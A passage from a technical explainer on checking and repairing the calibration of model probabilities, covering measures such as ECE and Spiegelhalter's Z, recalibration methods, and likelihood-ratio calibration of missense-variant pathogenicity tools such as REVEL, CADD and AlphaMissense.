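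A model might abstain whenever its confidence is low, which would produce some of this pattern even if stated confidence were a noisy estimate of the probability of being correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, but was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was correct. When a model says it is 90% sure, the figure may therefore reflect how likely it is to stand by the answer more than how likely the answer is to be correct.

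Yona and colleagues want a confident answer to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This standard is easier to meet, because the words only have to match the model's own behaviour, but current models mostly fall short of it. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to how consistently the model answers and 1 means a perfect match. Replacing a numerical confidence with "probably" or "I believe" adds another problem, because readers attach different probabilities to the same words, as Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*.

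Without a track record for the model, it is safest to start from its usual accuracy on similar questions and adjust only slightly for the stated confidence. A user with a few hundred checked answers can do better by counting how many of the "90%" answers were right, as long as the model, the prompt and the kind of question stay the same.

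## How are a model's probabilities checked and repaired?

An analyst checks a model's probabilities by comparing them with the outcomes of labelled cases not used in training. If the probabilities need repair, the analyst uses such cases to fit a function that converts each model output into an adjusted probability. Repairs often help, but they can make good probabilities worse. The usual measures of calibration can also miss large errors.

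### Expected calibration error

The most common measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts cases into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between prediction and frequency:

ECE = sum over bins of (n/N) × |o − p|.

Here n is the number of cases in the bin, N is the total, p is the bin's average prediction and o is the share of its cases that are positive.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. In the three-group example, the model with doubled log-odds predicts 1.2%, 15.5% and 69.2% for groups of 100 people whose risks are 10%, 30% and 60%. With one bin per group, its ECE is 10.8 percentage points. With a single bin, only the totals matter. The model predicts 86 ill people and there are 100, so the ECE is 14/300, or 4.7 points.

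Errors inside a bin can also cancel completely. Suppose a model swaps the two lower groups, giving 30% to people whose risk is 10% and 10% to people whose risk is 30%, and the analyst uses two bins split at 50%. In the lower bin, the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 20%. The ECE is zero, but 200 of the 300 patients get the wrong risk estimate.

Narrow bins avoid this but add noise. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts about 50% for the 100 cases in a bin, the observed frequency will differ from the prediction by four percentage points on average. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's difference, so these chance differences don't cancel between bins. Two models' ECEs are therefore comparable only when the bins and the number of cases are the same.

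In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show that without some assumption about the data, no choice of bins or other method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the true calibration error, however many cases there are. This is because the event's frequency could jump up and down between almost identical scores.

### Intercept and slope

Clinical statisticians often fit a small logistic regression instead:

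log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the prediction.

The *calibration slope* is β. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. The *calibration intercept* is the value of α when the analyst fixes β at 1. A positive intercept means the predictions are too low on average, and a negative one means they are too high. The ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) measures much the same thing and is easier to interpret.

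These numbers help in choosing a repair. For the ADNEX ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues report an O:E ratio of 1.23, an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93. The model predicted about 353 malignant tumours among the 894 women, but there were 434. The spread of its predictions was about right, so it mainly needed an upward shift.

The calibration intercept measures average error, so overestimates in one group can cancel out underestimates in another. The calibration slope captures only a straight-line relationship between predicted and actual probabilities on the log-odds scale. If the true relationship is curved, both numbers can equal their ideal values even though the model is miscalibrated.

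### Spiegelhalter's Z

Spiegelhalter's Z tests whether a model's Brier score is further from its expected value than chance would explain, assuming that the model is calibrated. With outcomes y coded as 0 or 1,

Z = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) / √(Σ(1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)).

Values beyond ±1.96 are evidence of miscalibration at the usual 5% level. The formula needs no bins, so Manokhin chose it to rank the 21 tabular classifiers.

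The factor 1 − 2p determines which errors the test can detect. It is zero at p = 50%, so errors there don't affect the result. It also changes sign there, so errors in the same direction on either side of 50% can cancel. Suppose a model predicts 20% for half the cases and 80% for the rest, and the event occurs in 10% and 70% of them, respectively. Every prediction is ten percentage points too high, but the expected value of the sum is zero. For rare events, where nearly all predictions are small, the factor is close to 1 and the test mostly compares the average prediction with the observed event rate.

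Z also grows with the number of cases. The doubled-log-odds model has a Z of 6.8 on 300 patients and would have 21.5 on 3,000 with the same errors. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues warn that calibration tests in general can miss a serious fault in a small study and flag a trivial one in a very large study.

The table compares the measures on three faulty models, each with three groups of 100 people. The "bent" model predicts 20%, 50% and 80% for groups whose actual frequencies are 25%, 40% and 85%.

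| Measure | Ideal | Doubled log-odds | Swapped groups | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 1 | 1.16 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Spiegelhalter's Z | 0 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 0 |
| ECE, one bin per group (points) | 0 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Average squared gap | 0 | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.005 |

The bent model passes four of the six checks perfectly. The swapped model has almost the same slope as the overconfident one, although its problem is that two groups are in the wrong order. A calibration plot would reveal both problems, which is why Van Calster and colleagues consider the plot, with confidence intervals, the key tool.

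### The drop in loss after recalibration

Another way to measure miscalibration is to repair it and see how much the loss falls. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare repair methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, always on test cases that were not used to fit the repair. Relabelling can't reduce refinement error, so any real drop in loss must come from a lower calibration error. If the loss rises, the repair made the predictions worse overall.

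ECE can improve even when a repair makes the model's predictions much worse. On ImageNet, one repair binned the probabilities for each of the 1,000 classes separately. It improved ECE by 2.8 points but lowered accuracy by 74 points. The Brier score worsened by 0.65, so checking it would have been enough to reject the repair.

The drop in loss depends on which repair functions the analyst tries. A repair that can only shift and stretch the log-odds leaves the bent model unchanged, because the model's calibration intercept and slope are already ideal, so the loss does not drop. A more flexible repair could lower the model's Brier score by 0.005. A small drop is therefore weak evidence of good calibration unless the repair could have fixed the likely faults.

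### Two measures from 2026

ECE counts a five-point gap the same everywhere. But a model that is right 50% of the time at 55% confidence makes 1.1 times as many errors as it should, while one that is right 90% of the time at 95% confidence makes twice as many. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose the *calibrated size ratio* to catch the second kind of error:

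CSR = (1/N) × sum over wrong answers of 1/(1 − confidence).

A calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers at 99% confidence gets about ten wrong. Each error adds 100 to the sum, so the sum is about 1,000 and its ratio to the number of answers is about 1. If the model gets 20 wrong, the ratio is 2, because a calibrated model would make that many errors on twice as many answers. A single wrong answer at 99.99% confidence adds 10 to the ratio but can change the ECE by only 0.1 percentage points. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that the ratio can be arbitrarily large while the ECE stays below 1/N.

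The ratio is designed to detect dangerous overconfidence and isn't a full check of calibration. Suppose half of a model's answers have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are always right. The halves have ratios of 2 and 0, which average to a perfect 1. The ratio also concerns confidence in the chosen answer, which is different from the probability of an event.

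Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, addresses the dependence on bins. It sorts the cases by predicted probability, multiplies each case's error by the next one's, and averages the products:

rankECE = (1/n) × sum of (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁).

Multiplying the errors of two neighbouring cases separates miscalibration from chance. If the model predicts p and the true frequency is c, the squared error of a single case averages (c − p)² + c(1 − c). The second term comes from chance and is present even if the model is calibrated. Two neighbouring cases have nearly the same p and c but independent outcomes, so the product of their errors averages about (c − p)². For example, if the model predicts 70% and the true frequency is 60%, the product averages about 0.01.

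Chatterjee and Barber prove that the expected value is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model and never exceeds the true average squared gap. It can be much smaller than that gap if the frequency changes erratically from one score to the next, but the difference shrinks as cases are added.

Avoiding bins makes RankECE less precise. With 1,000 cases and predictions near 50%, its value varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.008, and a model whose predictions are all ten percentage points too high scores only 0.01. Comparing the average prediction with the overall frequency would easily detect that error, because the standard error of the difference is only 1.6 percentage points. RankECE therefore seems most useful with many thousands of cases, or when the shape of the error is unknown.

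### Five ways to repair probabilities

All five repairs below need labelled cases, which should be separate from the training cases. If a network is nearly always right on its training data, its extreme confidence would seem justified there, so a repair fitted on that data would change little.

In the table, p is the model's probability, x is its log-odds, and S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

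| Method | Repaired probability | Fitted quantities | Effect on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | S(ax + b) | a, b | None if a > 0 |
| Temperature scaling | S(x/T) | T | None for two outcomes |
| Isotonic regression | Non-decreasing steps | Height and width of each step | Creates ties |
| Beta calibration | S(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c) | a, b, c | None if a or b > 0 |
| Venn-Abers | p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁) | Two isotonic fits per new case | Creates ties |

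**Platt scaling** multiplies the log-odds by a constant, a, and adds another, b. The analyst chooses both to minimize log loss on the labelled cases. For the doubled-log-odds model, the right values are a = 0.5 and b = 0. Halving the log-odds means taking the square root of the odds, so the model's odds of 1/81, 9/49 and 9/4 become 1/9, 3/7 and 3/2. These odds correspond to the true risks of 10%, 30% and 60%.

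Fitting two parameters takes some data, though not much. If the analyst estimated *a* from 300 labelled patients like these, the estimate would usually fall between 0.36 and 0.64. With 30 patients, the range would be about 0.05 to 0.95, and the repair could easily overshoot.

John Platt designed the method for the raw scores of support vector machines, and some software applies the same formula to p instead of its log-odds. That version changes the probabilities of a model that is already calibrated, because no a and b make S(ap + b) equal p for every p. In Berta and colleagues' 13 two-class image experiments, it reduced the Brier score by an average of 0.011, compared with 0.034 for the log-odds version.

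**Temperature scaling** is Platt scaling without the shift. A temperature of T = 2 also repairs the doubled-log-odds model. But a prediction of 50% stays at 50% whatever T is, so the method can't correct a model whose probabilities are all too high or all too low. For instance, training on equal numbers of each class when the base rate is 10% makes the odds nine times too high, which Platt scaling can fix with a = 1 and b = −2.2.

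With more than two classes, temperature scaling divides every class's log-probability by T. This never changes the model's top answer, but it can change which of two cases has the higher confidence. Suppose one case has probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and another has 48%, 26% and 26%. With T = 0.5, their top probabilities become 51% and 63%, so the second case now has the higher confidence.

**Isotonic regression** finds the non-decreasing function with the lowest squared error on the labelled cases. The algorithm sorts the cases by score and starts with their outcomes as estimates. Whenever an estimate is higher than the next, it merges the cases behind the two estimates and gives them all their average outcome. It repeats this until the estimates never fall. If six cases in order of score have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the second, third and fourth merge and the result is 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓,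 1, 1.

A step function can follow a bend that Platt scaling misses, but it needs more labels because every step has to be estimated. It also creates ties by giving different scores the same probability. The worst problem is at the ends. The top step becomes exactly 100% if the few labelled cases there all happened to be positive, and a single negative case at that score then gives an infinite log loss.

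**Beta calibration** adds one parameter to Platt scaling, so it can adjust the two ends of the probability scale differently. When a = b, the two methods are the same. When a = b = 1 and c = 0, the function returns p unchanged, so it can leave a calibrated model as it is. The fitting procedure doesn't allow negative a or b, so the function can't reverse the order of the scores.

**Venn-Abers** calibration gives less extreme probabilities than isotonic regression. It adds each new case to the labelled data twice, once as a negative and once as a positive, and runs isotonic regression each time. This gives two probabilities, p₀ and p₁, which the formula in the table combines into one.

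Suppose the top step contains 20 labelled cases, all positive, and a new case scores above them. Labelling the new case positive gives p₁ = 100%. Labelling it negative adds it to the step and gives p₀ = 20/21, or 95.2%. The combined probability is 21/22, or 95.5%, whereas isotonic regression would have given 100%. If new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, the pair of probabilities has a mathematical guarantee of calibration, but the combined probability does not.

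### When repair helps and when it harms

A repair removes some miscalibration but adds some estimation error. A standard approximation for the added log loss is k/(2n), where k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of labelled cases. Platt scaling fits two parameters, so with 300 cases it adds about 0.003. Miscalibration adds 0.071 to the log loss of the doubled-log-odds model, so the repair removes far more loss than it adds. If miscalibration added only 0.001, the repair would make the model worse on average.

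In the 30-task study of tabular data, Venn-Abers calibration cut XGBoost's log loss by 12.6% but raised CatBoost's by 2.1%. It improved log loss in 85% of XGBoost's test folds but in only 24% of CatBoost's. CatBoost's Z moved 32% closer to zero on average, so an analyst who looked only at Z would have approved a repair that made the probabilities worse overall. The largest gain Manokhin reports is for the neural network TabM, whose log loss fell by 21%.

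Across all 21 models, Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Venn-Abers reduced log loss by an average of 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.75%. Isotonic regression made log loss slightly worse, though it improved the Brier score by 3.7%. These averages can mislead because a few very bad models improve a great deal. Platt scaling improved log loss in only half of all cases, and beta calibration, the most reliable method, did so in two thirds.

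These comparisons don't isolate the effect of recalibration, because Manokhin and Grønhaug took the labelled cases for it out of the training data, so each recalibrated model had also learned from fewer cases. Some of CatBoost's loss may come from the smaller training set. Beta calibration also raised the average AUC by 0.06%, which suggests that something besides recalibration affected the results, since a function that preserves the order of the scores can't raise AUC by itself.

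Berta and colleagues avoided this problem by applying every repair to the same fixed predictions. The table gives the average drop in loss for two-class tasks, from 314 experiments with advanced tabular models and 13 with image networks. Negative numbers mean the loss rose.

| Method | Brier score, tabular | Brier score, images | Log loss, tabular | Log loss, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling (log-odds) | 0.0025 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 1.02 |
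| Temperature scaling | 0.0014 | 0.028 | 0.012 | 1.02 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0015 | 0.030 | −0.029 | −0.23 |
| Beta calibration | 0.0025 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 1.12 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.0016 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 1.15 |

The image networks gained more than ten times as much as the tabular models on the Brier score. Their log loss fell by more than 1, which suggests that some of these networks had been almost certain of wrong answers. The 95% intervals for the average gains on tabular data all include zero. In 84 further experiments with advanced tabular models, on tasks with more than two classes, Venn-Abers made both losses worse. The models were held fixed in these experiments, so losing training data isn't the only way repair can do harm. In 520 such experiments with older kinds of tabular model, Venn-Abers made almost no difference on average.

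Isotonic regression again improved the Brier score and worsened log loss, which is consistent with its tendency to produce probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues saw the same fault with their size ratio. They trained XGBoost on 15 datasets and called a result risky if the ratio was more than one standard deviation above 1. This happened on 6 datasets with the raw outputs, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling. With a stricter threshold of three standard deviations, the counts were 2, 10 and 0.

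For a two-outcome model with a few hundred labels, Platt scaling on the log-odds or beta calibration seems the best starting point. Venn-Abers is a reasonable alternative when there are more labels and the calibration plot is curved. If a model already looks calibrated, the analyst should keep the original outputs unless the repair lowers the loss on new cases.

Whether recalibration appears to help also depends on the measure used. When Van Calster and colleagues applied logistic recalibration, which is much the same as Platt scaling, to ADNEX, its Brier score and log loss improved, but its classification accuracy at the 10% cut-off got clearly worse. More women now had a predicted risk above 10%, so the model flagged more malignant tumours but also more benign ones. Accuracy counts a missed malignancy and a false positive equally, although a 10% cut-off implies that the missed malignancy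 is nine times as bad.

### Why a monotone repair can't add ranking quality

A repair that never reverses the order of two scores can't correct a pair that the model ranked wrongly. At best, it gives both cases the same probability. A strictly increasing repair, such as Platt scaling with a > 0, doesn't change the AUC, as the earlier proof showed. A repair also can't separate patients who have the same score but different risks, because its only input is the score.

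Repairs that create ties can change the AUC slightly, because the AUC counts a correctly ranked pair as 1, a wrongly ranked pair as 0 and a tied pair as ½. Where higher scores go with higher risk, merging two scores lowers the AUC because it ties more correctly ranked pairs than wrongly ranked ones. Merging can raise the AUC only where the model's order was worse than chance. Manokhin states that every non-decreasing repair leaves the AUC unchanged, but the proof does not account for these ties.

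### A minimal checking routine

1. Collect labelled cases from the population in which people will use the model, and keep them out of training.
2. Fit any repair on one part of these cases and check it on the rest. If there are several candidate repairs, choose between them before looking at the final test cases.
3. Report the AUC for ranking, and a calibration plot with the intercept and slope for calibration. Add the Brier score or log loss before and after repair, next to the score for predicting the base rate.
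4. Give an uncertainty interval for every number.

Van Calster and colleagues also recommend reporting net benefit and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the event.

The *bootstrap* is a simple way to get the intervals. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, recalculates every measure, and repeats this, say, 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure form its interval. For ADNEX, this gave an AUC of 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93), an O:E ratio of 1.23 (1.17 to 1.29) and a slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05). The underestimation of risk is therefore well established, while the slope is compatible with the ideal value of 1.

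Intervals matter most at the ends of the scale, where there are often few cases. The screening model in the first section gave 40 people a 70% probability of being ill, and 28 of them were. The observed frequency matches the prediction exactly, but with only 40 people, the 95% interval for the true frequency runs from about 55% to 82%.

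## How much is a single score worth as evidence?

A score's weight as evidence is its likelihood ratio. Even a perfectly calibrated probability combines this ratio with the base rate of the data used for calibration. To use the score where the base rate is different, or alongside other evidence, we first have to remove the original base rate.

### Removing the old base rate

Let π₀ be the share of positives in the calibration data and p the stated probability. If the model is calibrated on those data, Bayes' rule gives

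p/(1 − p) = likelihood ratio × π₀/(1 − π₀).

Dividing by the prior odds leaves

likelihood ratio = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds of the case at hand gives the posterior odds for that case.

The screening model in the first section was calibrated on 1,000 people, 10% of them ill. An output of 70% corresponds to odds of 2.33. Dividing by the prior odds of 1/9 gives a likelihood ratio of 21, the same as we got earlier by counting people. The probability of illness given this output then depends on how common the illness is where a doctor uses the model.

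| Base rate | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/99 | 0.21 | 17.5% |
| 10% | 1/9 | 2.33 | 70% |
| 30% | 3/7 | 9 | 90% |

One easy mistake is to keep the 70% in a population where only 1% are ill. Another is to treat the stated odds as a likelihood ratio and multiply them by the prior odds, which counts the base rate twice. In the original population, this second mistake would give odds of 2.33 × 1/9 = 0.26, or a probability of 21% instead of 70%.

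The odds implied by a calibrated score equal the likelihood ratio only if half of the calibration cases were positive. In that case, a score of 80% has a likelihood ratio of 4. If only 10% of the cases were positive, the same score has a likelihood ratio of 36.

The correction relies on four assumptions:

- The model is calibrated at the output in question. If its stated odds are twice what they should be, the likelihood ratio is too.
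- π₀ is the balance that the calibration actually reflected. If 10% of the cases were positive but the developer gave each positive nine times the weight, the right value is 50%.
- Positives in the new population get the same spread of scores as positives in the calibration data, and the same goes for negatives. Only the mix of the two may change.
- The new prior doesn't already make use of the score.

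The third assumption is the hardest to check. For instance, it fails if the new clinic sees milder cases of the disease and the model gives milder cases lower scores.

### Why the AUC doesn't give the weight of a score

An AUC of 0.90 sounds like strong evidence, but for a typical positive case it may not be. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 among healthy people and mean d among ill people, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an AUC of 0.90 means d = 1.81. Dividing one normal curve by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a score x:

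likelihood ratio = exp(dx − d²/2).

A typical ill person scores d, which has a likelihood ratio of exp(d²/2) = 5.2. That raises the probability of illness from a prior of 1% to only 5%. Other ill people get very different ratios from the same model.

| Position among ill people | Likelihood ratio | Probability, from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.26 | 0.3% |
| 25th percentile | 1.5 | 1.5% |
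| Median | 5.2 | 5.0% |
| 75th percentile | 18 | 15% |
| 95th percentile | 102 | 51% |

About 18% of ill people get a score with a ratio below 1, which is evidence against the disease. The single figure of 0.90 summarizes all of these cases.

The figures also depend on the assumption that scores follow normal curves. A yes/no test that is positive for 99% of ill people and 19% of healthy people has an AUC of 0.90, and so does one that is positive for 81% of ill people and 1% of healthy people. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 5.2 on the first test and 81 on the second.

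The ROC curve contains the missing information in its slope rather than its area. Zeiberg, Tejura and colleagues (2025), in *Gene-based calibration of high-throughput functional assays for clinical variant classification*, point out that the likelihood ratio at a given score, the *local likelihood ratio*, is the slope of the curve at that score. The likelihood ratio for everyone above a cut-off is instead the slope of the straight line from the curve's lower left corner to the point for that cut-off.

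The likelihood ratio for scoring above a threshold can differ a lot from the ratio for scoring exactly at it. In the normal example, 50% of ill people and 3.5% of healthy people score above d, so a score above d has a ratio of 14, but a score of exactly d has a ratio of 5.2. For this reason, Zeiberg and colleagues object to rules that treat every result past a threshold as equally strong evidence. Such rules overstate the evidence from results just past the threshold and understate it for results far beyond.

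### Measuring the ratio at one score

Clinical genetics has a well-developed method for estimating local likelihood ratios for *missense variants*, which replace one amino acid in a protein with another. Laboratories have to decide whether such a variant is *pathogenic* (disease-causing) or benign, and many computer tools give it a score. Under 2015 guidelines from two American professional bodies, the ACMG and the AMP, these scores could count only as "supporting" evidence, the weakest kind, below "moderate", "strong" and "very strong".

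Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, asked what 13 tools' scores were really worth. For a score s they wanted

lr(s) = density of s among pathogenic variants ÷ density of s among benign variants.

They took 11,834 classified variants in 1,914 genes from ClinVar, a public database of classifications submitted by laboratories. Where lists of a tool's training variants were available, they left those variants out, because a tool can look more accurate on variants it has trained on than it really is. They also used 363,894 unclassified rare variants from gnomAD, a database of genetic variation in the general population.

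Few variants share exactly the same score, so Pejaver and colleagues counted the variants in a narrow window around each score. They widened the window until it held at least 100 ClinVar variants and 3% of the gnomAD variants, with smaller minimums at the ends of the score range.

Suppose the classified set has 4,000 pathogenic and 8,000 benign variants, and one window contains 60 pathogenic and 40 benign ones. The window holds 1.5% of the pathogenic variants and 0.5% of the benign ones, so the local likelihood ratio is 3.

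The base rate of pathogenic variants in this window is 60%, but that figure reflects what laboratories submit to ClinVar. Pejaver and colleagues used gnomAD to estimate the base rate among rare variants in disease genes. They repeatedly drew a known pathogenic variant and removed the gnomAD variant most similar to it. Close matches are plentiful at first, but once the pathogenic-looking variants are gone, the distance to the nearest remaining match starts to rise quickly. The share removed by that point is the estimated base rate, which was 4.41%, or prior odds of 0.0461.

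They then gave each benign variant in the window extra weight to match this base rate. In the example, the weight is (4,000/8,000)/0.0461 = 10.8, and the probability becomes 60/(60 + 40 × 10.8), or 12%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from a likelihood ratio of 3 and a prior of 4.41%. The weighting changes the probability but not the likelihood ratio, because the ratio compares the share of each class that falls in the window.

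To allow for error in the estimate, Pejaver and colleagues repeated it on 10,000 bootstrap samples and used a one-sided 95% confidence bound instead. With 60 and 40 variants in the window, the lower bound on a ratio of 3 is about 2.1. A score reaches a level of pathogenic evidence only if the lower bound is high enough at that score and at every higher one. For evidence that a variant is benign, they used the upper bound in the same way.

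Pejaver and colleagues used an earlier model by Tavtigian and colleagues to convert the guidelines' verbal levels of evidence into likelihood ratios. Very strong evidence has a likelihood ratio of c, strong evidence the square root of c, moderate evidence the fourth root and supporting evidence the eighth root. The value of c must make the guidelines' combinations of evidence reach a probability of 90% for "likely pathogenic" and 99% for "pathogenic".

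With a prior of 4.41%, c is 1,124. For example, the guidelines classify a variant with one strong and one moderate piece of evidence as likely pathogenic. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.0461 by 33.53 for the strong evidence and 5.790 for the moderate evidence gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. With the 10% prior that Tavtigian and colleagues had assumed, c is 350.

| Level | Ratio needed, 4.41% prior | Probability from this evidence alone | Ratio needed, 10% prior | Probability from this evidence alone |
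|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.406 | 10% | 2.08 | 19% |
| Moderate | 5.790 | 21% | 4.33 | 32% |
| Strong | 33.53 | 61% | 18.7 | 68% |
| Very strong | 1,124 | 98% | 350 | 97% |

A variant with supporting evidence and nothing else is therefore still about 90% likely to be benign under the 4.41% prior. A score's likelihood ratio does not depend on the choice of prior, but its evidence level does. A ratio of 2.2 counts as supporting evidence under the 10% prior and as no evidence under the 4.41% prior. Both priors are in use. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, for example, calibrates AlphaMissense and other models with the 10% prior and c = 350. Comparing evidence levels between two studies can therefore mislead if their priors differ.

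### What the tools' scores were worth

Four of the 13 tools (BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4) could provide strong evidence that a variant is pathogenic and at least moderate evidence that a variant is benign. A REVEL score, which combines the outputs of several other tools, counts as supporting evidence of pathogenicity from 0.644, moderate evidence from 0.773 and strong evidence from 0.932.

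No tool reached very strong evidence for pathogenicity. The method makes that level nearly impossible to show, because a single benign variant in a window can rule that level out. With the class sizes in the example above, a window of 99 pathogenic variants and one benign variant has a ratio of only 198.

The cut-offs that developers recommended for their tools did badly. PolyPhen-2's cut-off of 0.902 had a local likelihood ratio of 1.99, just short of supporting evidence. CADD's cut-off of 20 had a ratio of 0.157, so a score of exactly 20 is about six times more common among benign variants than among pathogenic ones. Laboratories that treated that score as a sign of disease were raising the probability of pathogenicity when they should have lowered it. CADD scores become supporting evidence for pathogenicity at 25.3 and moderate evidence at 28.1, but the cut-off of 20 puts all of these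 variants in one group. It also flags 65% of the gnomAD variants, although only about 4% of gnomAD variants should be pathogenic.

Pejaver and colleagues also tried calculating one ratio for all scores past each threshold. They rejected this because the evidence then reaches the required level only on average. The method could also place the threshold for supporting pathogenic evidence below the one for supporting benign evidence, so that a score between them would count as evidence for both.

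The local thresholds were tested on 9,114 variants added to ClinVar in 2020. In every interval except PhyloP's moderate one, which fell slightly short, the likelihood ratio was at least as strong as the interval's evidence level required. This is good evidence that the thresholds don't just fit chance features of the first dataset.

It doesn't rule out circular labels, however. Laboratories have long used such tools when classifying variants, so ClinVar may list some variants as pathogenic partly because a tool gave them a high score. That would make the tool's likelihood ratio look too high in both datasets. Leaving out the variants a tool was trained on doesn't solve this. Pejaver and colleagues suggest re-examining classifications in which a score that was not extreme enough was decisive.

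The window method also needs thousands of classified variants. Zeiberg and colleagues studied laboratory experiments that measure what variants do to one protein. They had far fewer classified variants for these experiments, so they fitted smooth curves instead. They assumed that every group of variants is a mixture of functionally normal and abnormal ones, and that the results for each kind follow their own bell-shaped but possibly lopsided curve. They also required that a more abnormal result never count as weaker evidence of pathogenicity.

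This model limits the likelihood ratio that any score can have. If 95% of pathogenic variants and 5% of benign variants are functionally abnormal, even the most extreme score has a likelihood ratio of at most 95/5 = 19, which isn't enough for strong evidence under the 4.41% prior. Such a limit seems realistic, because an extreme score can only show that the protein is damaged, and some damaged proteins don't cause disease.

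### AlphaMissense: from "8 out of 10" to 10%

AlphaMissense, a deep network from Google DeepMind, scores missense variants from 0 to 1 and ranks them well. In *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested it on 6,103 pathogenic and 4,353 benign variants that were new to the databases, and its AUC was 0.88. Among the tools they compared that combine other tools' scores but ignore how common a variant is, the best one matched this AUC.

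AlphaMissense's scores also look like probabilities. DeepMind's *File descriptions* (2023) says the published scores "can be interpreted as the predicted probability of a variant being clinically pathogenic". According to *Understanding pathogenicity scores from AlphaMissense*, a training guide from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), about 8 out of 10 variants that score 0.8 should turn out to cause disease.

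Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, applied Pejaver and colleagues' method to AlphaMissense, using the same datasets and 4.41% prior. Supporting evidence starts at a score of 0.792. At that score, the method guarantees a likelihood ratio of about 2.406, which gives a probability of about 10%, whereas the guide's reading gives 79%. The developers' cut-off for "likely pathogenic", 0.564, does not qualify as evidence under this method.

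How much of this gap is due to the base rate rather than miscalibration depends on the class balance of the calibration data. EMBL-EBI's guide says that the developers rescaled the raw outputs with a logistic regression fitted to ClinVar variants, but doesn't say what share of those variants were pathogenic. We can still work out the answer for plausible shares.

One natural assumption is an even split between pathogenic and benign variants. Another is that one third are pathogenic, as in a set of ClinVar variants that the developers had kept out of the calibration. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* (Passi, Amittai and Schneidman-Duhovny, 2025) used this set, which had 18,765 pathogenic and 37,603 benign variants after some filtering. The calibration data may have had a different balance, but this one does occur in ClinVar data.

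If the scores were perfectly calibrated on data with either balance, dividing the stated odds by the prior odds would give these likelihood ratios:

| Score | Stated odds | Ratio if half were pathogenic | Ratio if a third were pathogenic | Bergquist and colleagues' lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.564 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 2.59 | Below 2.406 |
| 0.792 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 7.63 | 2.406 |
| 0.906 | 9.64 | 9.64 | 19.3 | 5.790 |
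| 0.990 | 99 | 99 | 198 | 33.53 |

At a score of 0.792, the odds fall from 3.81 to 0.111, a factor of 34. If pathogenic and benign variants are evenly split, the change in base rate accounts for a factor of 22 and leaves a factor of 1.6 unexplained. If one third are pathogenic, it accounts for a factor of 11 and leaves a factor of 3.2. On the log-odds scale, the change in base rate explains 87% of the gap in the first case and 67% in the second. In Bergquist and colleagues' reference population, a perfectly calibrated 79% would become 15% in the first case and 26% in the second.

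So most of the gap is probably due to the base rate, which would explain all of it if 61% of the calibration variants were pathogenic. Some of the rest arises not from miscalibration but because 2.406 is a lower confidence bound, and the best estimate of the ratio at that score is higher.

One check for miscalibration doesn't require knowing the class balance. Taking the log-odds of an AlphaMissense score undoes the final step of the logistic regression. *HapScoreDB*, a database of protein scores, does this to recover values that are linear in the network's raw output. A different class balance would add the same constant to all the log-odds, so it can't affect the ratio between the odds at two scores.

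The odds implied by the score rise 26-fold between 0.792 and 0.990, but the lower bound on the likelihood ratio rises only 14-fold. This suggests the highest scores are somewhat overconfident. Part of the shortfall may come from wider error margins at the top of the scale, where benign variants are scarce. The evidence for overconfidence is therefore weaker than the evidence for a base-rate effect.

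The 0.564 cut-off shows both problems in this section. The developers chose it so that 90% of the variants above it would be pathogenic. That figure is an average over all scores from 0.564 to 1, and a variant at the cut-off has a stated probability of only 56%. The 90% also depends on the base rate. If half of all variants are pathogenic, it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9 for the group above the cut-off. With the same ratio, the pathogenic share of that group would be 82% if one third of all variants were pathogenic, and 29% at a base rate of 4.41%.

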